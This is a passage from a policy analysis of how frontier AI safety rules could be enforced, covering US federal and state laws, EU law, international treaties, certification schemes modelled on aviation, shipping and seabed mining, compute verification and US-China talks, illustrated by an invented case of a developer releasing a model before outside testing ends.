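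The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas of transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, although the word "new" could be read as sparing laws already in force. If the bill passed in that form and the Commerce Department enforced it weakly, states could not fill the gap with their own rules. Their only remedy would be to sue under the federal law, which a state attorney general could do after opting in.

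Supporters wanted one national rule. Representative Scott Peters, quoted in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, contrasted the bill's uniform standards with a patchwork of fifty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the group's assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, not just those on frontier AI. The three frontier laws have nearly identical definitions, so they create little inconsistency, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can file similar reports in three places.

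### After the November 2026 elections

On 19 November, Trahan published a new outline of her bill that includes "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal law does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The new version would also require disclosures about, and audits of, AI systems that help build their successors.

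Courts would have to decide what "more protective" means. Illinois has stronger whistleblower rules than New York, but both have much lower penalties than the federal bill. If judges compared whole laws, a state could lose a good clause because of a weak one. Comparing the laws clause by clause would be simpler.

Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That makes a federal law more likely, but passing one would still be hard. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. If the president vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each house, which means about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act also has to be reintroduced, since unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. An exit poll found that AI and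 data centres mattered a lot to more than half of voters, which might persuade some Republicans to support a law.

The states may move sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more states and will hold 30 governorships. They also won the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas. The new attorneys general can enforce existing consumer protection laws even if no legislature passes new ones.

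### Courts and staff

One of developers' two main constitutional arguments against state laws is that a state may not regulate business outside its borders. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states. A state can usually set conditions on what is sold there. New York, for example, may have more trouble regulating a model whose only link to the state is that someone there opened it on a laptop.

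Free speech could be the more serious problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law, which made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. The court thought this probably forced the companies to speak on contentious matters. A developer could make the same objection to publishing its views on catastrophic risk. The state would answer that it wants facts about a product, such as who tested it and what they found. A requirement to disclose facts is easier to defend than one to disclose opinions, so a rule that companies publish test results would probably survive a legal challenge more easily than a rule that they explain which risks they find acceptable.

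A law that survives in court still needs people to apply it. California and Illinois send incident reports to their emergency agencies, which usually deal with disasters such as fires and floods. New York chose its regulator of banks and insurers, which has experience examining reluctant companies. It will recover its costs from the developers, so its budget should be manageable. Hiring will be harder, because a state has to compete for specialists with the companies it supervises. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and its work extended well beyond frontier models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that California has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI.

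### The case for public enforcement and the case against

A public regulator can bind a company without its consent, whereas every private scheme described so far would let Meta stay outside. Its investigators can also compel evidence. In the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*, the law professor Zephyr Teachout points out that enforcers find out what happened even when a company says it meant no harm.

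Public officials are also accountable in a way that evaluators and industry boards are not. Voters can remove an attorney general who ignores a dangerous release, and a court can overrule one who alleges a violation that did not occur. The columnist adds that AI companies tend to support regulation only if they designed it themselves.

The case against government regulation is partly that regulators may not yet know enough to write good rules. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma in which early rules may lock in bad policy, while late ones leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to avoid this by requiring companies to disclose what they do, so that later laws can draw on better evidence. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics also objected to the audits and data sharing in an earlier draft of the federal bill. They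 have a point about security, because a regulator that holds every developer's unredacted records would attract spies just as an industry body would.

Uncertainty justifies keeping a detailed cyber test out of a statute, but it doesn't justify letting companies choose whether to report a theft or admit an evaluator, since those duties produce the missing evidence. The more troubling objection is that a federal administration that wants its developers to beat China's could leave every power in the FRONTIER Act unused. A federal law that overrides state law would then be worse than three small state laws.

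### The early release under US and EU law

Suppose the American developer in the invented case releases its model in 2027, while the evaluator is still testing. Under the state laws, the outcome depends on the developer's own framework. If the framework includes a promise to wait, the developer has broken that promise and could owe $1 million in each of the three states, for a total of $3 million, or 0.15% of the $2 billion it gains. If the framework contains no such promise, the developer may not have violated the laws, provided it honestly discloses how much outside testers were involved.

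A developer could also drop a promise from its safety framework before releasing a model that would break it. New York gives developers 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it, so the developer could release the model the day after the change and explain it three weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the previously published version still applied, but the penalty at stake would be $1 million.

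Now suppose Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act in its July form, and that federal rules require every developer to wait for the evaluator. At $1 million a day, a single violation that lasts 60 days costs $60 million, which is still small compared with the gain. An emergency order could do much more. If the Secretary of Commerce issues one on day 10 and the developer obeys, the developer keeps about $330 million of the gain. The order would expire on day 55, so the Secretary would need a final order to cover the last five days of testing. If the developer defies the orders and sells for the whole period, it owes another $500 million and is still more than $1.4 billion ahead. Criminal charges would deter its managers far more than the fines would deter the company. But the Secretary can't issue the emergency order without finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and here nobody knows whether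 the safeguards work.

In Europe, the French rival can take its evidence to the Commission. The French government can't act alone, because the Act gives the Commission exclusive power over general-purpose models. If a quarter of the early sales came from Europe, those sales would total $500 million. The maximum fine is $1.8 billion, because it depends on worldwide revenue. If the developer expected any fine to be the maximum, a 28% chance of being fined would make the early European launch unprofitable.

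The developer can avoid that risk by launching in Europe two months late. It gives up $500 million, keeps the other $1.5 billion, and probably breaks no European rule on release. Europeans get a tested model, but in the meantime Americans use an untested one, and criminals can use it from an American account to attack a European hospital. China can do even less about a developer that doesn't offer its models there, such as OpenAI, because there are no sales for China to suspend.

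## Agreements between governments to police their own developers

Only the American government can stop an American developer from selling an untested model to Americans. Since harm from such a model can cross borders, other governments have a reason to seek a promise that the American government will stop these sales. In return, they would promise to restrain their own developers.

Governments that agree to police their own developers usually do so by treaty. A treaty binds the states that join it, and companies normally can't join. Most governments prefer this, because they would give up some of their own authority if a treaty let foreign officials punish their companies.

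### What a government owes when its company breaks the rule

A government is legally responsible for only some of what its companies do. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a company's act counts as the state's own if, for example, the company exercises government powers or follows the state's instructions. Neither condition covers a developer that releases a model early to win customers.

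The government may still have broken a duty of its own. Many treaties require "due diligence", meaning that a state must take reasonable steps to prevent a harm, such as passing laws, supervising companies and acting against violations. In 2006 Argentina sued Uruguay at the International Court of Justice over pulp mills on their shared river. The Court said that preventing pollution requires rules for private operators and "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing them. It found no proof that Uruguay had failed at this, but ruled in 2010 that Uruguay had approved the mills without properly notifying Argentina. Argentina got nothing beyond the ruling, and the only mill that had been built, which opened in 2007, stayed open.

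Under a similar AI treaty, the United States could meet its duty even if an American developer broke the rule, as long as it had a serious law and enforced it. If it never passed the law, it could break the treaty even with every developer following the rule. The president couldn't use Congress as an excuse, because a state can't rely on its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

The other governments would have few good remedies. They could go to an international court only if the United States had accepted its jurisdiction. After a serious breach, they could suspend their own obligations, but that would let their own developers skip the tests too.

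### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires each party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf.

For all other companies, governments have much more discretion. The Council of Europe's convention requires each party to "address risks and impacts" from private actors in a way consistent with the convention's purpose. Each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration later. Two governments might both claim to comply even if one threatened developers with large fines and the other argued that voluntary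 pledges were appropriate measures.

The EU took the stricter option. The European Commission (2025) proposed a declaration that would commit the EU to apply the convention's obligations to companies through the AI Act and other EU law. Under the proposed decision, reproduced by EU Monitor, the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through these laws, so a developer that already follows them shouldn't expect a second set of duties. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly regretted that the convention doesn't cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

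Even this flexible treaty had not entered into force by September 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The United States, the UK, Canada and Japan had signed it. Portfolio cites an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". A government improves its reputation by signing, while ratifying means work in parliament and, once the treaty is in force, monitoring by a conference of the parties. Over time the conference could establish what the treaty's vague clauses require, though it would not be a court and could not impose sanctions.

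### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a treaty-like system that does have a sanction. An International AI Organization would certify countries and leave each country to regulate its own developers. (Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which would have to live under such a system.) It would work roughly as follows:

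1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards, which the organisation keeps up to date with national regulators.
2. Each country puts the standards into its law. For example, it might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, for the companies that train them, and for large data centres. The data centres would have to turn away unlicensed developers.
3. The organisation checks whether the country has adopted the standards and can reliably enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
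4. Certified countries ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified ones. They may also stop exporting AI chips to them.
5. To keep its own certificate, a country must have these trade restrictions in its law.

The fifth step is optional but useful. Governments often fail to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would prefer that another government did it. If the restrictions are already in every participating country's law, they apply automatically, and a government that wants to spare the offender has to make the political effort to lift them. However, Trager and colleagues accept that if one important market left, others could follow.

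A country that lacks the staff to watch a frontier developer could ask the international organisation to do it. Countries with leading developers would use their own regulators, which would keep most trade secrets away from an organisation that rivals might use for spying. But the organisation would then know least about the most dangerous models, and would often have to trust what American officials told it about American developers.

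Some evidence supports using trade sanctions to enforce treaties. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. But governments may accept trade penalties mostly in treaties they expect to keep anyway, so adding a penalty to a treaty they want to break might have less effect.

#### Aviation

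The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it can't ground airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses countries against the UN agency's standards and can restrict airlines from those that fall short. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, whose airlines could then keep their existing US flights but not add new ones. Mexico reformed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023.

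Trager and colleagues note that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried many thousands of times more passengers in 2019. This is weak evidence for the audits, since aircraft, engines and navigation also improved greatly. Mexico's case is better evidence because a specific sanction preceded a specific reform, but it also shows a country with a large market putting pressure on a smaller neighbour.

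Aviation has had more trouble with mistakes by a leading regulator. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The second of the aircraft's two fatal crashes happened on 10 March 2019. China grounded it on the 11th, the EU on the 12th and the United States on the 13th. A generally good regulator can still be too slow to act on its own country's manufacturer. Foreign governments helped because they could ground the plane without first proving that the American system was inadequate.

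#### Shipping

Every merchant ship has a flag state, the country that registers it and is responsible for its safety. The owner can choose that country. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which register many ships with no other connection to them, account for more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity. Critics call such registries "flags of convenience", because a registry that competes for fees has a reason to be lenient.

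Ports provide a second check, because their inspectors can board a foreign ship, list its faults and detain it until the owner repairs them. Under a 1982 arrangement, European countries and Canada share inspection results and rank flags as white, grey or black. Ships with badly ranked flags face more inspections, and ports can ban them after repeated detentions. Pierre Cariou and colleagues studied Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and found far fewer faults at a ship's next inspection. Open registries can also be good ones, as Liberia and the Marshall Islands have shown by staying on the white list.

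But inspectors can do little about a ship that never visits a strict port. Since 2022 many old tankers carrying Russian oil have moved to registries with little oversight, and some have sailed under false flags. A developer can't change countries as easily as a tanker changes registries, because it needs staff and enormous data centres. But it could rent computing power in a lenient country, so Trager and colleagues want licences for data centres as well as developers.

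#### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force, founded by the G7 in 1989, has 40 recommendations on preventing money laundering and publishes "grey" and "black" lists of countries with weak controls. It isn't based on a treaty and can't fine countries. Banks and investors impose much of the punishment. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

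Countries do change their laws in response. Average compliance with the recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, according to task force figures quoted by Trager and colleagues. The same review found that almost all the countries assessed were still rated low or moderate at getting private companies to prevent money laundering, so many had improved their laws without getting much better results. An AI inspector could make the same mistake by certifying a country that has a strong law but too few people to enforce it.

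Powerful countries are also harder to list. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but didn't blacklist it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

All three systems work best when a country needs the others more than they need it. In AI, most countries are in that position, but the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, are not. A certification system could therefore do much to prevent AI flags of convenience but have little influence over the two governments that matter most.

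### The deep seabed, where companies owe duties directly

Deep-seabed mining is the main precedent for an international regime that binds both companies and governments. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made the International Seabed Authority responsible for the mineral resources of the ocean floor outside national jurisdiction. A company that wants to explore there must sign a contract with the Authority and have a sponsoring state.

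The company owes its contractual duties directly to the Authority, which can inspect its work, fine it and, after serious and persistent violations, suspend or end the contract. The company can challenge these penalties before a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, and the Authority normally has to wait for that process to finish before enforcing them. However, it can issue an emergency order to stop work to prevent serious environmental harm.

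The sponsoring state must make sure that the company complies. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, sponsored a company and worried that an accident could bankrupt the country. The Authority asked the chamber what a sponsoring state is responsible for, and the chamber answered in an advisory opinion in February 2011.

The state must do its best to make the company comply, but it doesn't guarantee the result. Its duty requires laws, administrative measures and active supervision, so a contract with the company isn't enough. The state must take more care when the activity is riskier, and the care required can change as knowledge improves. It also has some duties of its own, such as taking a precautionary approach. Poor countries have to meet the same standard as rich ones, because the chamber feared that companies would otherwise look for sponsoring states "of convenience".

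A state is liable for damage only if it failed in its duties and that failure caused the damage. If the state met its duties and the company can't pay, the victims may get nothing, so the chamber suggested a trust fund to compensate them. An AI treaty would need a similar fund, since a cyberattack could easily cause more damage than a developer can pay for.

With this design, a government reluctant to police its AI companies can't block a case by doing nothing. The Authority can act against the company under the contract while other states pursue the government for poor supervision. But the design works only if the company needs the Authority's permission.

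#### Mining under American law

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, explored the Pacific seabed through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored. In 2025, the Authority had still not finished its rules for commercial mining. On 24 April that year, President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits. Five days later, the company's American subsidiary applied under a 1980 US law to mine seabed that the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary had been exploring under a contract with the Authority.

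The United States never joined the convention and maintains that Americans may mine the deep seabed under US law. In July 2025 the Authority's governing council asked for an investigation into whether its contractors were complying with their contracts. In January 2026 the American agency in charge combined the exploration and mining procedures to speed them up, and the company applied for a larger area.

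The Authority could end the subsidiaries' contracts, but it can't cancel an American permit. Members of the convention can also apply pressure, because they have agreed not to recognise claims to minerals that a company obtains outside the system. The company worked with a Swiss shipping contractor and a Japanese smelter, and both countries are members. Similarly, an AI developer that left an international regime might still need chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. But only a determined government would cut off a leading American developer.

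### What governments could verify

A government that restricts its own developers wants to know that other governments are doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's large-scale AI work, which uses thousands of advanced chips for months. According to the paper, inspectors must confirm both that a country used its declared computing as it described and that it isn't hiding any other computing.

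| Layer of verification | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run | Unsolved technical problems, and the chips' supplier may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and trusted computers rerun part of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
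| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal violations | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and its power use shows that they ran at full capacity for 100 days, or one million chip-days. If the declared projects account for only 800,000, inspectors know that the developer used the other 200,000, equivalent to running the whole data centre for 20 days, for something else. They would still have to rerun parts of the declared projects, in case the developer had exaggerated their size to hide a secret one. To find an undeclared data centre, inspectors would need a different method, such as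 intelligence or satellite images.

Each layer is supposed to provide evidence on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat several. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but many of the devices either don't exist yet or are untested against a determined opponent. They expect states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work in a country that punishes dissent. The paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

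An agreement on outside testing might need less than this, because the dates of the release and the tests are easy to establish. It is harder to prove that the model on sale is the one the evaluator tested. Limits on training, or on using AI to build better AI inside a company, would depend much more on equipment that is still unproven.

### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' official accounts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology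 "super intelligence".

Neither commitment required a developer to do anything. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no starting date for the channel at the time and didn't say which incidents would qualify or what each side would share. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), to which Chinese companies including Alibaba and Tencent contributed, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

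The talks came closer to addressing shared testing in November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange could help officials later agree on a common method, but it wouldn't commit either government to requiring the tests.

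Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement covers what the two governments do with their own forces, so no regulator has to apply it to companies. Trump also said that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In the same week, his administration tightened controls on exporting AI chips and on Chinese companies renting them remotely.

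Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two governments can agree on. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to slow down. The November agreement suggests that at least a little more was possible.

### Proposals for a treaty

Most proposals for an AI treaty are much stricter than anything these governments have discussed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several, including plans by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, and by the campaign group PauseAI. The proposals mostly use the amount of computing in a model's training to determine whether the model is regulated, because bigger training runs tend to produce more capable models and inspectors can count chips.

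| Proposal | Regulation starts at | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ operations | Reserve development above 10²⁴ for one multinational laboratory, in a related plan |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Reserve models above this level for a joint laboratory, and ban those above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Require national licences and restrict trade with uncertified countries |
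| PauseAI | 10²⁵, among other measures | Make further development depend on evaluations |

The lowest threshold is 10,000 times smaller than the highest. California's law starts at 10²⁶ operations, so every model it covers would be illegal under Bilge's ban. Governments would find it easier to agree on a higher threshold, but they would have to lower it as developers learned to get the same capability from less computing.

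Scholefield and colleagues recommend a "conditional" treaty. Above a threshold, auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and its internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The American and British institutes currently have far less power, and developers can turn them away. Scholefield and colleagues also acknowledge that evaluators don't yet know how to design tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. If an institute halted a project worth billions on the basis of such a test, the developer's government would probably dispute the decision.

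Governments could also create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and can refer violations to the UN Security Council. But the United States and China can both veto the Council's decisions, so either could block sanctions against itself.

In September 2026, 21 countries and the EU also issued a joint statement on AI. A joint statement can help governments find out who agrees with them, but unless it is a treaty, it gives no country a legal claim when another lets its developers break a rule. Britain hopes for a global agreement at the G20 in November 2027, which is more ambitious because the prime minister has spoken of ratifying the agreement.

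#### Ratification, secrecy and national champions

Ratification could be especially hard in the United States. The Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, the same share it needs to override a veto, so Democrats would need Republican votes. A president can join some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can leave them just as easily. The United States joined the 2015 Paris climate agreement that way and has since left it twice.

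Governments can sometimes reach agreements quickly, and even coordinate without a treaty. Trager and colleagues note that 52 countries negotiated the convention behind the International Civil Aviation Organization in about a month in 1944. Through the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, governments coordinate sanctions without ratifying anything. A small group of governments could start in the same way, though it would do little about AI safety if it left out both the United States and China.

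Military AI is another gap. The Council of Europe's convention excludes national security activities, and Trager and colleagues' proposal covers only civilian AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that countries often exempt defence from their civilian AI rules and regulate it through unpublished documents. Frontier developers sell to armed forces as well as civilian customers, so a government could avoid an inspection by declaring a model military.

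Governments may also not want to catch their own companies breaking the rules. In November 2026 Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their "substantial lead" and called them "our shield" against foreign AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). Officials who believe this would see a two-month delay as weakening the country's defences. They might still accept it if they were confident that Chinese developers would wait too, which is why verification matters so much. But a government has less to gain from a common rule if it expects to win the race.

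### The early release under a treaty

Suppose the three governments in the invented case have promised in a treaty to impose the testing rule, and the United States has passed a law with a maximum fine of $10 million. The American developer releases its model early anyway, and the US regulator opens an investigation.

The developer keeps nearly all of its $2 billion, but the United States could claim that it met its duty by passing a law and enforcing it. France and China could reply that due diligence requires a fine large enough to deter, and a tribunal might agree with them years later. Their quickest response would be to let French and Chinese developers skip their own tests. That would make everyone less safe, and it would work as a threat only if the United States feared untested Chinese models more than it valued the early release.

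Under jurisdictional certification, the international organisation would have to decide whether one badly handled case made the whole American system inadequate. It could hardly finish that review within the 60 days of early sales. If it withdrew the certificate, the other members would have to bar American AI products, and American developers might together lose $40 billion a year in revenue from those countries (another invented figure). Most of the loss would fall on companies that had obeyed the rule, which would give them a strong reason to demand that Washington punish the offender. But European banks and hospitals would lose tools they use every day, and the organisation's inspectors would know that when deciding whether to withdraw the certificate.

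A regime like the one for the deep seabed would do better, at least in principle. The developer would have a contract with an international authority, which could order it to suspend sales and fine it without waiting for the American government. As under a self-regulatory body with compulsory membership, an early order and a $500 million fine would together make the release unprofitable if the developer obeyed. The United States would have to help enforce the order and the fine. But if the United States had never joined the regime or had since withdrawn, it could offer the developer an American licence, as it offered The Metals Company a way to mine outside the International Seabed Authority's system.
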